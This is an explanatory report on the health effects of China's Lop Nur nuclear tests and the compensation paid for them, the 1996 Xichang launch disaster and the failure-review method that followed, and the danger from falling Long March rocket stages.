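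Those records justify a proper investigation, but they cannot show what caused the cancers. That would take a cohort study, in which researchers follow a defined group of people for decades and compare illness rates among those who received higher and lower radiation doses. Comparing a whole province with the rest of the country cannot separate the effects of radiation from those of age, diet, infections or medical care. Makhijani and Ruff know of no official Chinese study of the health effects.

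Memories can also be misleading. Alexis-Martin quotes a Uyghur man who recalled sand and smoke darkening the sky around 1989 and 1990 and took this as a sign of nuclear tests. By then, China had tested only underground for nine years, so he may well have seen ordinary dust storms.

### Fallout in Kazakhstan

Tohti's memory of 1973 fits the measurements better. *Evidence of radioactive contamination of the Abai Region, Kazakhstan* (Harbron, Lipikhina et al., 2024) reviews soil, plant and milk samples that scientists collected near the Chinese border in the weeks after tests at Lop Nur. The samples contained iodine-131 and other short-lived fission products well above background levels, and contamination was worst after the hydrogen bomb tests of June 17, 1967, and June 27, 1973. All Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk were underground in those years, so the Chinese tests are by far the most likely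 source.

Soil in the region has since returned to background levels. *Plutonium isotopes in Northern Xinjiang, China* (2020) calls the contribution of the Chinese tests to northern Xinjiang negligible, because the winds blew fallout away from the area, and traces the extra plutonium in the northwest mainly to Semipalatinsk. This is compatible with the Kazakh samples, because plutonium in soil builds up over decades, while iodine in milk reflects the fallout that arrived in a particular week. One or two fallout clouds could have given children a significant thyroid dose and left little plutonium in the soil.

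Harbron and colleagues are still working out how large the doses were, partly from teeth and the bricks of old buildings. Tooth enamel keeps a trace of radiation that laboratories can measure decades later. Zhumadilov, Hoshi and colleagues used this method in *Lop Nor Influence investigation to population of Kazakhstan* on residents of three settlements about 1,000 kilometres from Lop Nur. If the Chinese authorities allowed it, researchers could do the same in Xinjiang to replace some of the missing meter readings.

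### Soldiers and residents

The government has done more for the soldiers of Unit 8023, the detachment that carried out the tests. A former member told the *Sunday Times*, in an investigation summarised by UPI (2009), that his job was to enter the blast zone after an explosion and retrieve equipment. Survivors also said they had picked up radioactive debris with their bare hands.

Veterans began petitioning for help in the 1970s, according to Yang Xiaoping's *Compensation Measures for Victims of Nuclear Testing in China*. A 1979 State Council policy linked benefits to the dose received. Someone exposed to 50 to 90 mSv at one time could get up to 100 yuan on leaving the job. For 100 to 1,000 mSv, the policy provided four years of medical follow-up, then a job arranged by the local government and check-ups every other year for 15 years. A dose of 100 mSv is more than 2,000 times the average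 in the Gansu towns. Officials evidently thought some soldiers might have received serious doses, though the policy does not show how many did.

After a new wave of petitions around 2004, the government extended medical certification across the country. From 2007 it paid 100 yuan a month to veterans who were sick or poor, had no certified disability, and were unemployed or lived in the countryside. It also funded surgery and living support for veterans' children with congenital disabilities. Yang notes that other nuclear powers passed special compensation laws, whereas China compensates veterans through military pensions and social insurance. Many veterans struggle to prove their case because their radiation doses are unclear.

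It is uncertain whether radiation harmed the veterans' children. LABRATS, a group that campaigns for people affected by nuclear tests, describes a study of 200 veterans in which eight of their children had leukaemia, against a natural rate of three in 100,000. That rate appears to be annual, so more cases would be expected over a whole childhood, but eight would still be remarkable unless the families were selected because of their illnesses. Studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no inherited effects.

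Residents have received much less. The payments reported in 2008 went to soldiers and some civilians who took part in the tests, which doesn't describe people who only lived downwind. The *Sunday Times* also found party documents from 2007 in which delegates asked for a special hospital for people exposed to radiation in Xinjiang, and for compensation and a study of radiation sickness near Dunhuang in Gansu. The government rejected both requests.

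According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Without land there is no life*, Uyghurs protested against the tests in Xinjiang and eastern China during the 1980s and 1990s, but the authorities suppressed the demonstrations and continued testing. The biggest improvement for people downwind was the move to underground testing after October 1980. China has not resumed atmospheric testing since, though it is unclear whether concern for their health played any part in the change.

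China has not published a full account of the tests' yields and detonation heights, the fallout readings from Xinjiang, or the health data needed for an independent study. Lop Nur is still a military base. The San Juan Daily Star's *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests* reports new deep shafts there that could allow China to resume testing quickly. The Foreign Ministry dismissed such claims as "clutching at shadows". Norwegian People's Aid's *Is It Safe?* notes that public statements about nuclear testing in late 2025 revived the argument over whether some states secretly conduct very small nuclear explosions. This gives the military another reason to keep outsiders away from the site.

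## What went wrong at Xichang in 1996, and what did the space industry change?

Early on February 15, 1996, a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, took off from the Xichang launch centre in Sichuan province carrying an American-built communications satellite. It tipped over almost at once, flew sideways down a valley and exploded on a hillside beside the centre's main gate. The official death toll is six. Long March rockets had failed repeatedly in the years before the accident and became very reliable afterwards, which makes it one of the best cases for the view that Chinese state programs can learn from disaster.

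### Twenty-two seconds

In the 1990s, China sold cheap launches to foreign satellite operators. Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang* reports that Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, agreed in 1992 to pay $56 million for a launch on the Long March 3B, which had not yet flown. The price was about half that of a European launch. The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology (CALT), the state organisation that designs the Long March rockets, saved time by building the 3B largely from two earlier models.

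The launch team held the countdown twice. An American engineer wrote in his diary that the launch window opened at 2:51 a.m. and that the Chinese waited nine minutes "for no reason", so as to lift off at 3:00, a luckier number. (Later accounts put this hold at 2 minutes 51 seconds before liftoff, apparently a misreading of the clock time.) With about a minute to go, the team held for another 45 seconds. The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)* reports that Zhang Heng, who was covering the launch live for state television, remembered being told there was a problem but never found out what it was. The team evidently could pause the countdown on live television, though nobody has publicly connected either hold with the part that failed.

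The fault was in the inertial platform, which a rocket uses to tell which way it is pointing. Gyroscopes keep a small platform steady inside a set of pivoting frames while the rocket turns around it, and sensors measure the angles between them. Electric motors hold the frames in position. The Long March 3B had a new, lighter platform with an extra "follow-up" frame, which prevents two of the other frames from lining up and locking. When the motor on that frame lost its current, the platform drifted. The control system wrongly registered this drift as a tilt of the rocket and swivelled the engines to correct it.

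He Zhuming, the rocket's deputy chief designer, said in a 2003 television documentary that the team knew of "special issues" with the platform before the launch. By his account, they replaced it, the replacement passed its tests, and everyone was confident. His account is too brief to show whether the earlier trouble was related to the fatal fault. It suggests that the pre-launch tests were not good enough to catch a bad unit, but it doesn't mention any engineer asking for a delay and being overruled.

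China in Space's *Intelsat-708* reconstructs the flight from video. The rocket began to pitch over before it cleared the launch tower and was horizontal about 12 seconds after liftoff. It started to break up in the air, then hit the hillside with most of its fuel still on board. The impact site was 1,850 metres from the pad by the official measurement.

The rocket's self-destruct system was of no use. As Chen Lan explains in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, controllers at Xichang could not trigger it in the first 15 seconds, because an explosion then would have wrecked the launch site. The automatic system also waited 15 seconds after detecting a fault, so that controllers could choose a safer place for the wreckage to fall. That left them about seven seconds to act. The rule had some justification, since people were also sheltering near the pad. But it meant that if a rocket went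 wrong immediately, nobody could stop it from reaching the houses and dormitories by the gate.

### How many people died?

Flight International reported an early count of four dead and 52 injured, citing China Great Wall Industry, the state company that sold the launches. On March 2 the official news agency Xinhua reported six dead, 57 injured and more than 80 houses damaged, which remain the official figures.

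Chinese witnesses agree that some of the dead came from the launch team. In 2012 a CALT official paid tribute to two of them, Qian Zhiying and Yang Linzhen. A trajectory designer was climbing to a roof to watch the launch when the blast threw him out of a stairwell window and killed him. He Zhuming had heard that two or three villagers also died, which would bring the total to four or five. In one version of Zhang's story, a commander at the control centre that night put the number at seven. In another version the commander's number is "several", which sounds similar to "seven" in Chinese.

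Western estimates of the death toll went as high as 500 after Israeli television showed smuggled footage of flattened houses in March 1996. The most detailed Western account comes from Bruce Campbell, an American safety specialist who helped prepare the satellite. On the night of the launch he saw dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, gathering at the main gate in their best clothes. In the morning he found the area wrecked and full of soldiers. An American colleague wrote that every house for several hundred metres was level with the ground. Smithsonian magazine concluded that the deaths among villagers "could easily have run into the hundreds", based on these accounts and on unnamed witnesses who described trucks carrying what looked like covered bodies. Campbell saw no bodies. Chinese witnesses also remember trucks, but say they carried boxes of documents from a ruined office building.

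How many villagers died depends mostly on whether they were at home. At three in the morning, people would normally have been asleep in the houses that collapsed. Chen Lan cites interviews with local farmers who said the launch centre had been evacuating villages since 1984, and that for early night launches it showed films in school playgrounds and gave the children sweets. Six people had died in a launch accident a year earlier, so the staff had good reason to take the evacuation seriously. But it was not strict. Some elderly villagers always refused to leave, and the engineers who died had apparently ignored the order. The size of the area the order covered is also uncertain. China in Space implies that everyone within 2.5 kilometres of the pad already had to leave in 1996, but Chen Lan dates that rule to 1998.

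The other main evidence is the population of Mayelin, the largest village nearby. Chen Lan estimates that it had between 500 and 1,000 residents at the time of the accident, and it had about 1,200 in 2007 and 1,600 in 2010. Five hundred deaths would have destroyed the community, and it is hard to see how it could then have grown so fast. But Campbell found on a later visit that the village beside the gate had vanished. In a comment beneath the China in Space article, a reader suggests that Chen Lan confused Mayelin village, which stood at the gate, with Mayelin town, a kilometre away. If so, the population figures are much weaker evidence.

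Chen Lan also argues that nobody could have kept hundreds of deaths off the Chinese internet for 17 years. This is less convincing given that officials kept the far larger toll at Banqiao secret for three decades. The survivors are better evidence against a toll in the hundreds. A guard at the gate, no more than about 100 metres from the explosion, was thrown into a ditch and lived, and so did most of the people who had stayed in a building some 200 metres away. The official toll could well be a few deaths too low, but it could be hundreds too low only if the evacuation failed almost completely, and there is decent evidence that it mostly worked.

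### Commercial pressure and the New Year

None of the detailed Chinese or American accounts mentions an order to launch before the Chinese New Year. A political deadline can only be inferred from the launch date, four days before the holiday, and that inference is not strong, given that the team was willing to hold the countdown on air.

Commercial pressure is much better documented. Customers had booked ten satellites on Long March rockets for 1996 and 1997, and the next one, Apstar 1A, was due to fly within weeks. China also put a paying customer's satellite on the first flight of a new rocket, when it could have flown a dummy payload first. If a rush caused the accident, Drexel and Kelley were right to describe it as a rush for business. But even the business pressure is documented only in general terms, and nobody has produced a record of a test that the team skipped because of it.

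### The insurers

The accident was one of a series of Long March failures. In December 1992 a Long March 2E lost the Australian satellite Optus B2, and in January 1995 another exploded with the satellite Apstar 2, killing six people on the ground. Flight International counted three commercial satellites lost in nine launches since 1990. On August 18, 1996, six months after the Xichang disaster, the third stage of a Long March 3 shut down early and left the satellite ChinaSat-7 in a useless orbit.

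China's explanations of the first two failures had been poor. The inquiry into Optus B2 blamed neither the rocket nor the satellite, and the one into Apstar 2 blamed unusual turbulence. *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*, by the U.S. House Select Committee that produced the Cox Report, says that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite on the way up, failed both times. It cites the two failures as an example of a fault that recurred because the first analysis was inaccurate or incomplete.

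By 1996 the insurers had lost patience. At a meeting in Beijing on March 14, Chinese representatives told them that the 3B's inertial platform had failed, but that there was no cause for concern because Apstar 1A would fly on an older rocket with a different platform. The insurers replied that they would cover Apstar 1A only after they had received a final report on the root cause and an independent team had reviewed it. They had no legal authority over a Chinese launch site, but in practice they could hold up the program because a satellite owner would be very reluctant to fly without insurance.

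The review committee that China set up in April was not fully independent. The president of the state aerospace corporation convened it and appointed Wah Lim of Loral as chairman. Loral had built the lost satellite and had another booked on the next Long March 3B. But the committee's six members came from the United States, Germany and Britain, and Chinese officials had no say in their promotions.

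### How closed-loop failure review works

The Chinese name for closed-loop failure review, *guiling*, means "returning to zero", and the aim is to bring the number of open faults down to zero. An investigation has to meet five technical conditions before it can close. Engineers must

1. locate the fault precisely,
2. explain the mechanism by which it caused the failure,
3. reproduce the failure,
4. fix the cause, and show that the fix works,
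5. check for the same weakness in other products.

Five more conditions concern management. Managers must establish clearly how the problem arose, determine who was responsible, carry out the corrective measures, deal seriously with those at fault, and improve the rules that let it happen.

It is unclear exactly when the method began, though people usually trace it to the failures of the mid-1990s. *Meticulous quality management in aerospace project* (2011), a paper from the state space corporation, cites a written industry guide to the method, QJ3183, dated 2003. The 3B investigators may therefore have worked without the full list of ten conditions, and the list may owe as much to earlier and later failures as to the 3B's. Their investigation still shows clearly why each technical condition is needed.

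By the end of February 1996, the investigators had traced the failure to the inertial platform, and they then settled on a broken wire to the motor of its inner frame. But radio data from the flight showed the platform swinging back and forth three times, and one broken wire did not seem enough to cause that. The Chinese engineers suggested that the broken ends had touched and separated three times during the flight.

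To reproduce the failure, the Chinese engineers connected real platform hardware to a computer that simulated the rest of the rocket. With the inner-frame wire broken, the simulation matched the flight data for about the first six seconds of the 22-second flight. The review committee accepted the wire as the most probable cause but would not call it proved until a simulation matched the whole flight. It also noted that a single break could make the platform swing repeatedly even if no wires touched, and that the reading from the follow-up frame had stayed oddly flat. The engineers attributed the flat reading to that data channel's poor resolution.

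According to the U.S. House Select Committee, the engineers continued their simulations from May 20 to June 20 but could not get the inner-frame theory to match all 22 seconds. When they simulated a loss of current to the follow-up frame's motor, the results matched the whole flight. They then examined other platforms from the same production batch and found a bad joint between gold and aluminium in the module that powered this motor. The two metals can form brittle compounds where they meet, a familiar problem in electronics. The platform on the rocket had been destroyed, so nobody could inspect its joint. The conclusion rests on the simulation and the similar units, which together make a strong case.

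The first list of fixes shows what would have happened without the third condition. It included better soldering, pull tests on the joints and X-rays of the wires, and most of it addressed a fault that had not occurred. The industry could have carried out every item and still launched again with the same defective power module. Some proposals were useful anyway, such as testing the platforms against loud, launch-like noise. Later measures included double wiring for all the platform's moving connections.

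The search of the production batch is a good example of the fifth condition, and the argument over Apstar 1A is a less comfortable one. China's representatives reasonably argued that the older platform was a different design, but they did so before they knew what had gone wrong with the new one. Apstar 1A flew successfully on July 3. According to the Chinese chronology in The Space Review, the last tests on the 3B's platform ended three days later.

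There is less evidence on the management conditions. China told later customers that it would train all employees in quality control and link their pay to quality, which fits the requirements for corrective measures and better rules. Public accounts do not name anyone as responsible for the bad joint or mention a punishment. Long Lehao, the 3B's chief designer, has talked about the failure in public many times, so it does not seem to have ruined his career.

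The requirement to deal seriously with those at fault could undermine the other requirements, since an engineer who expects punishment may describe a fault vaguely. The method works best on faults that nobody can hide, such as one that destroys a rocket. It is less certain to reveal small faults before launch.

### The international standard and the Cox Report

In 2015, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a version of the method as an international standard, ISO 18238. The procedure in ISO's *Space systems* (2015) closely follows the five technical conditions, although it requires engineers to reproduce the fault only "when necessary". Its 12 steps start with reporting the problem and then containing it, which can mean stopping work or recalling products before anyone knows the cause. The standard also lists points at which an organisation should review its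 open problems, including just before launch. It describes the process as a mixture of methods from aerospace organisations around the world, so the process is only partly Chinese in origin. None of the steps involves punishing anyone, and the last is to recognise the team's work and disband it. ISO confirmed the standard in 2021 and is now reviewing it again.

The Cox Report, published in 1999, objected to the foreign help that the 3B investigators had received. Under its charter, the review committee was to assess China's corrective measures as well as the cause of the accident, and to hand over its working papers. Because rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common, the U.S. House Select Committee argued that advice on quality control and testing could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. The Select Committee did not know whether any missile used the 3B's platform, and it described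 the potential benefit as incremental. The U.S. government had already halted the review committee's work in May 1996. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million, including money for its own export controls, without admitting that it had deliberately transferred technology. In 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites as weapons exports, which largely ended China's business with American satellite makers.

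China in Space considers the Cox Report politically motivated and exaggerated. The report had a reason to play up the review committee's influence, because the more the foreigners had helped, the worse the breach of export law. In the Chinese chronology, the engineers identified the follow-up frame by mid-May, earlier than in the American version, and the foreigners get little credit. But in both versions, the engineers abandoned the wrong theory only after outsiders had questioned it. The best evidence that the outside review improved safety comes from the Cox Report itself, which condemned the review but concedes that without it, pressure to get on with the next launch might have led China to accept the flawed analysis and suffer another failure.

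### Did the correction last?

The Long March 3B returned to flight 18 months after the disaster and succeeded, although its satellite had to use some of its own fuel to correct an inaccurate orbit. After the ChinaSat-7 failure in August 1996, Long March rockets flew about 75 times without another failure until August 2009, when a 3B left an Indonesian satellite in too low an orbit.

Some of the improvement probably came from experience with designs that were no longer new. But most of this run of successful launches came after American export rules had driven away many of the customers whose insurers had insisted on the review. The industry kept up its standards without those customers, which is better evidence of lasting change than the first successful launches.

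People near the launch site became safer as well. The authorities moved one village, Bayi, to a site eight kilometres from the pad. According to Chen Lan, they also tightened the evacuation rules in 1998. Spent rocket stages that land near villages far downrange are a separate problem, because they fall even when the launch succeeds.

The response to a failure in 2011 is the clearest sign that attitudes had changed. On August 18 a Long March 2C failed because of a faulty connection between an engine and its control system. China was about to launch Tiangong-1, its first small space laboratory, on a different Long March model. Sixth Tone's *Why China's Aerospace Industry Needs Technological Heroes* recounts that some people wanted to go ahead because that rocket was built to a different and better-tested specification. China had made the same argument to the insurers in 1996, but this time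 the mission's own commanders rejected it. They postponed the launch by 40 days and had the connection strengthened, while staff at the desert launch site struggled to keep the laboratory dry in unusually heavy rain.

Tiangong-1 flew on September 29, two days before China's National Day. The episode shows that commanders could delay a prestigious mission because of a fault in another rocket, but it is unclear whether they would have delayed it past the holiday if the repair had needed another week.

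A test with higher stakes followed in July 2017, when the second Long March 5, China's largest rocket, fell into the Pacific. Stephen Chen reported in *China's moon programme takes a hit due to Long March rocket failure* that experts expected delays to lunar exploration and the planned space station. Engineers had to redesign part of the main engine, and the rocket did not fly again until December 2019. Chang'e-5, a mission to bring back rocks from the Moon, slipped from late 2017 to November 2020. The leadership badly wanted both projects but still accepted a stand-down of almost two and a half years. However, the rocket's next payloads were irreplaceable, so caution was also the best way to complete the projects.

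The same applies to the safety of astronauts. In November 2025, three of them were about to return to Earth in the Shenzhou-20 capsule when China's space agency found small cracks in its window, which it attributed to debris. The agency postponed the return and brought them home nine days late in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had carried up the next crew. The new crew then had no safe way home until an empty replacement arrived on November 25. The agency publicly changed its plans for a prestigious national mission because of cracks that might have been harmless, though a danger to three famous people would have been hard to ignore.

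### Complaints from inside

The filmmaker who wrote the Sixth Tone essay had worked with the space industry and believed that its failure reviews had got worse since 2011. In September 2016 he went to film the review of a failed Long March 4C. A staff member refused, then after an argument let him film only people from the launch site and nobody from the main state contractor. Experts from several organisations spoke, and he wrote that many of them rambled on without accepting any responsibility. He thought the industry was turning into a bureaucracy, and noted that around 2013 four of its senior officials had left to become provincial governors.

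This is one man's impression of one meeting, and he may have been annoyed about the filming. But the rocket makers had similar complaints about the method. *Innovation and practice of closed loop problem solving management* (Hu, 2016), a conference paper from CALT, lists what limited its effectiveness there: engineers identified problems inaccurately, analysed causes inadequately, proposed corrective actions that nobody could carry out, and were unclear about which other products a lesson applied to. These shortcomings affect nearly all the method's technical conditions. CALT responded by building a searchable record of old faults so that engineers could recognise a new one faster. That would help with forgotten lessons, but less with people who fill in the forms only to get through the meeting.

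Satellite records also suggest that ground tests miss many faults. *A brief review of ground and flight failures of Chinese spacecraft* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,298 faults found on the ground and 2,593 that appeared in orbit, for 120 Chinese spacecraft launched between 2000 and 2017. If the records are complete, ground tests found only about a third of the faults. Many of the rest were probably minor, since spacecraft can survive many small faults. Even so, many problems can go undetected during a long run of successful launches.

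### Two failures in 2026

On January 17, 2026, the third stage of a Long March 3B malfunctioned and China lost the satellite Shijian-32. This ended a streak of 296 successful Long March launches over five years and nine months, according to *Failed flights* (Zhao, 2026) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. The previous failure, in April 2020, also occurred in the third stage of a 3B. The count is a little generous, because in March 2024 an extra upper stage on a Long March 2C left two lunar spacecraft in the wrong orbit. Controllers eventually rescued them, according to SpaceNews' *China hit by dual launch failures*.

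A streak of this length is still strong evidence of reliability. If each launch had a 3 percent chance of failing, the probability of 296 successes in a row would be 0.97^296, or about one in 8,000. With a 1 percent chance, it would be about one in 20. The true failure rate during those years was probably below about 1 percent, compared with three losses in nine commercial launches from 1990 through the Xichang disaster.

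The second failure of 2026 came on August 10, when a Long March 7A carrying the satellite ChinaSat-4B exploded about 85 seconds after leaving the coastal launch site at Wenchang. The 7A had failed only once before, on its first flight in March 2020, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *China says Long March 7A rocket launch failed after flight anomaly* (2026). The 7A shares an upper stage design with the 3B, but that stage would not yet have been running after 85 seconds, so the fault that caused January's failure is very unlikely to have caused this one.

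The Star's *Too high, too fast?* (2026) linked the explosion in its headline to China's "intense launch schedule". The schedule had become faster. China in Space's *TJSW-26A Sent Towards Geostationary Space From Wenchang* (2026) reports that CALT flew the Long March 7 series six times in 2025 and hoped for twelve flights in 2026. New facilities let crews prepare two rockets side by side and reportedly cut the work before each launch from 35 days to 19. People's Daily Online's *China's Wenchang Spacecraft Launch Site logs its 50th launch mission* (2026) describes another Long March 7A taking off successfully on July 29, 12 days before the explosion.

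That pressure on output is documented, but there is no evidence yet that it caused the failure. Working in parallel can shorten a schedule without removing any tests, but it can also tire people out and leave less time to study the data from one flight before the next. Two failures in a year are also not enough to prove that standards have slipped. The official launch numbers imply at most 68 Long March flights between New Year and November 11. If the failure rate were still 1 percent, the chance of two or more failures in that many flights would be about 15 percent. If the rate had been only a third of a percent, the chance would be about 2 percent, and the two failures would be more worrying.

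Xinhua admitted the Long March 7A's failure on August 10, the day it exploded, but by August 21 officials had not released any information about why the rocket broke apart, according to Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Chinese Long March 7A rocket explodes 85 seconds after liftoff satellite lost* reported that videos from private accounts seemed to be disappearing from Chinese social media or sinking in its search results. A Long March 12 with the same type of engine flew successfully on August 16. Long March launches continued through the autumn, and Global Times' *China launches new satellite into space* (2026) reported the 677th on November 11. It is unclear whether the 7A has returned to flight.

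Six days is much shorter than the 40-day delay in 2011. The engineers may have quickly seen from the flight data that the engines were not to blame, in which case flying them again was reasonable. Or they may have reasoned, as China's representatives did in March 1996, that the next rocket was different enough from the one that failed. In 1996 the insurers could insist on finding out the cause. ChinaSat-4B belonged to China and may have been a military satellite, so there was probably no foreign insurer to insist on this.

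## Why do Chinese rocket stages still fall on or near people?

On June 22, 2024, a Long March 2C took off from Xichang carrying a Chinese-French astronomy satellite. The state contractor declared the launch a complete success. Soon afterwards, what appeared to be the rocket's spent first stage fell beside the village of Xianqiao in Guizhou province, trailing yellow-orange smoke as villagers and their children ran. Nothing had malfunctioned. Rockets drop their lower stages as they climb, and those from China's inland launch sites usually come down on land.

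### Inland sites and drop zones

China built its first three launch sites, Jiuquan, Taiyuan and Xichang, during the Cold War. It put them deep inland to protect them amid tensions with the United States and the Soviet Union, as SpaceNews explains. Rockets usually head east to gain speed from the Earth's rotation, and one flying east from Xichang crosses several hundred kilometres of farmland and villages. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) usually launch from a coast and drop their stages in the ocean.

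Engineers can calculate roughly where a stage will land from its planned height, speed and direction when its engines stop, because after that it falls much like a thrown stone. Wind, small differences in thrust and the stage's tumbling spread the possible landing points over an area called the drop zone. Before a launch, the authorities warn pilots to avoid the airspace and order residents out of their homes.

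These evacuations can be huge. ABC News' *China's Space Launches Send People Below Running for Cover* (2013) put the number evacuated for the Chang'e-3 moon mission at more than 180,000, while Physics Today's *Debris from Chinese launch damages two homes* (2013) gave 160,000. Suining, a county under the flight path in Hunan province, had evacuated villagers for 30 launches since 1990. But debris hitting a granary there woke a farmer and his wife nine minutes after the 1 a.m. Chang'e-3 launch, so the evacuation was evidently incomplete.

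Residents told to evacuate sometimes stay in the area. Gan, Xiong and Yee, in *Suspected Chinese rocket debris seen falling over village after launch, video shows*, describe an official notice telling residents of a town near Xianqiao to leave buildings an hour before the launch, spread out over open ground and watch the sky. This makes some sense, since a farmhouse would not stop a falling booster and people who see one coming can run, but it works much less well at night.

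### Toxic propellants

Many of the older Long March rockets burn unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH) with nitrogen tetroxide, which supplies the oxygen. The two liquids ignite on contact, so the engine needs no igniter, and they can be stored at ordinary temperatures. Both properties suited the missiles that the early Long March rockets were based on.

Nitrogen tetroxide gives off a reddish-brown gas that forms acid in the moist lining of the lungs. The lungs can fill with fluid hours later, even in someone who felt well at first. UDMH enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs, damages the nervous system and probably causes cancer. A stage rarely burns all its propellant. Jones (2025) notes in *Chinese rocket booster falls to Earth, explodes near home* that the leftover propellant can make the stage explode when it hits the ground.

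An eyewitness at Xianqiao described a pungent smell and the sound of an explosion. Local authorities reported no immediate injuries, but the worst effects of the chemical involved may take years to appear.

### Near misses, payments and deleted videos

Xianqiao was one of several close calls. In November 2019 a booster from a Xichang launch destroyed a building but hurt nobody, according to MIT Technology Review's *A falling rocket booster just completely flattened a building in China* (2019). In December 2023 two boosters from a Long March 3B fell in the Guangxi region, one reportedly near a house. On the night of January 23, 2025, another Long March 3B booster exploded in the hills above a family home in Zhenyuan County, Guizhou, and a security camera recorded two family members reacting to the flash.

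The known casualties are few, probably in large part because of the evacuations. Fragments injured a boy in Shaanxi province in 2002, and ABC News mentions two reported cases of people killed by power lines that debris cut. But the record is incomplete, because it relies heavily on state media and villagers' videos. The notice near Xianqiao "strictly forbade" residents to photograph the debris or share videos of it, and some of the videos disappeared within two days.

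After the 2013 launch, the Xichang launch centre paid the farmer with the damaged granary 10,800 yuan, or about $1,770. A neighbour whose house was hit by a 1.5-metre fragment received 5,200 yuan. The payments were prompt, but too small beside the cost of a launch to give the centre much financial reason to change anything. Foreigners have a stronger claim on paper, because the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state absolutely liable for damage its space objects do on the ground but does not cover the state's own citizens.

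### The Long March 5B

The Long March 5B endangered people much farther away. China built it to lift the modules of its space station. In its original form it had no upper stage, so its core stage went into orbit with the payload, whereas most first stages fall back within minutes. The core could not steer itself down afterwards, so it circled until drag from the upper atmosphere brought it down.

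Nobody could predict where the Long March 5B stage that fell out of orbit in 2020 would land. According to Spaceflight Now's *China’s massive Long March 5B’s rocket falls out of orbit* (2020), a one-minute error in the predicted re-entry time moves the landing point by about 500 kilometres, and the stage's path ran as far north as New York and as far south as Wellington.

Four Long March 5B core stages have fallen uncontrolled from orbit. The first came down over the Atlantic off West Africa in May 2020, and Scientific American reported that large pieces had apparently reached Ivory Coast. The second fell near the Maldives in May 2021. The third broke up within sight of Malaysia at the end of July 2022 and left debris on land and at sea. Orbital Radar lists the fourth as landing in the South Pacific on November 4, 2022.

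China's space agency replied in 2021 that most of the stage had burned up, according to MPR News' *China says most rocket debris burned up during reentry* (2021). That was probably true, but it did not answer the complaint. The Aerospace Corporation's *Reentry of the Long March 5B (CZ-5B) Rocket Stage Confirmed* (2022) puts the core's mass at 23 tonnes and says 20 to 40 percent of a large object usually reaches the ground, which would be roughly 5 to 9 tonnes. NASA accused China of failing to "meet responsible standards". Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astrophysicist who tracks satellites, said China had won its gamble but had still been reckless.

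### How to calculate the risk

Analysts usually calculate the risk to people by multiplying the casualty area by the population density under the stage's path. The casualty area is the total area over which the surviving pieces could hit somebody. It includes an allowance for the size of a human body for every piece, so many small fragments can have a larger casualty area than one large tank, even though the tank could wreck a block of flats.

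The Aerospace Corporation estimated that 88 percent of the world's people live where Long March 5B debris could fall. That was about 7 billion people in 2022, in a band covering some 335 million square kilometres of land and sea, or 21 people per square kilometre. Suppose the casualty area is 20 square metres, a figure that models give for some stages weighing only a tonne. The expected number of casualties is then

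20 × 0.000021 = 0.00042

or about 1 in 2,400. The United States, France, Japan and ESA use a limit of 1 in 10,000, so this stage would exceed it about four times over. To meet the limit, its casualty area would have to be under 5 square metres. The sum treats every point in the band as equally likely, whereas a real orbit spends more time near the band's northern and southern edges. For so heavy a stage, 20 square metres is also probably too low.

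The lack of casualties proves little, because even if the casualty area were 100 square metres, four such falls would have about a 99 percent chance of hurting nobody.

The risk adds up over many launches. This is the main concern of *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper based on their study in *Nature Astronomy*. More than 1,500 rocket bodies left orbit in the 30 years to May 2022, and the researchers estimate that over 70 percent came down uncontrolled. Adding up the population density under all their paths gave 0.015 people per square metre. If each had a casualty area of 10 square metres, the expected number of casualties was 0.15, equivalent to a 14 percent chance of at least one. The researchers put the chance for the following decade at around 10 percent.

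They think 10 square metres is too low, and one of their checks gave an average of 23. To avoid counting controlled descents, they also left out stages that fell within a week of launch, a rule that would exclude the last Long March 5B core, which fell after only four days. But nobody is known to have been hurt in those 30 years, and ESA still rates the danger to any one person below that of a lightning strike.

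Byers and colleagues found that an abandoned stage is at least three times as likely to re-enter over the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as over those of Beijing, Moscow or Washington, because many such stages are left over from launches to high orbits above the equator. Their estimate does not include the risk to aircraft, though one small fragment hitting a plane could kill hundreds of people. Later work described in Astronomy's *Rocket debris poses risks to aircraft operations* put the yearly chance of a stage re-entering through fairly busy airspace at 26 percent, though the chance of it hitting an aircraft is far smaller.

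### Other countries' stages

Other countries also leave rocket stages to fall. Worldwide, about 65 percent of launches to low orbit in 2021 left a rocket body there. The US Air Force waived the American risk rule for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018, on the grounds that compliant rockets would cost too much. NASA waived it seven times between 2008 and 2018, once for an Atlas V with an estimated risk of 1 in 600, higher than that of the Long March 5B in the example above. In 2016, two refrigerator-sized fuel tanks from a SpaceX stage landed in Indonesia.

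The Long March 5B stood out for its size. According to Byers and colleagues, about 40 stages a year fall uncontrolled, with an average mass of 2 tonnes, and the Chinese core weighed about ten times that. McDowell, quoted in *Huge Chinese rocket booster falling from space after launching space station module* (2022), thought American companies did a rather better job with their upper stages. The difference is greater for lower stages, which American and European rockets seldom drop near homes.

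### Remedies by late 2026

The most direct remedy is to launch from the coast. China opened the Wenchang site on Hainan island in 2016 and can also launch from ships off Shandong province. Launching from these places moves the drop zones out to sea, which is much safer, though fishermen and coastal villages still have to be careful. The Philippines issues warnings before some Wenchang launches, and Inquirer's *Suspected Chinese rocket debris wash ashore in Ilocos Norte* (2025) reported fragments on a remote shore there.

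For the inland sites, engineers have tested parachutes and grid fins, lattice panels that steer a falling stage. Both can shrink a drop zone, but Jones reported in 2025 that close calls were continuing despite the tests. According to SpaceNews, the state contractor has also said it will convert the Long March 2D from toxic propellants to kerosene and liquid oxygen. A 2D flew from Jiuquan on November 11, 2026, but it is unclear whether the conversion has happened. The Long March 3B was still flying from Xichang in January 2026.

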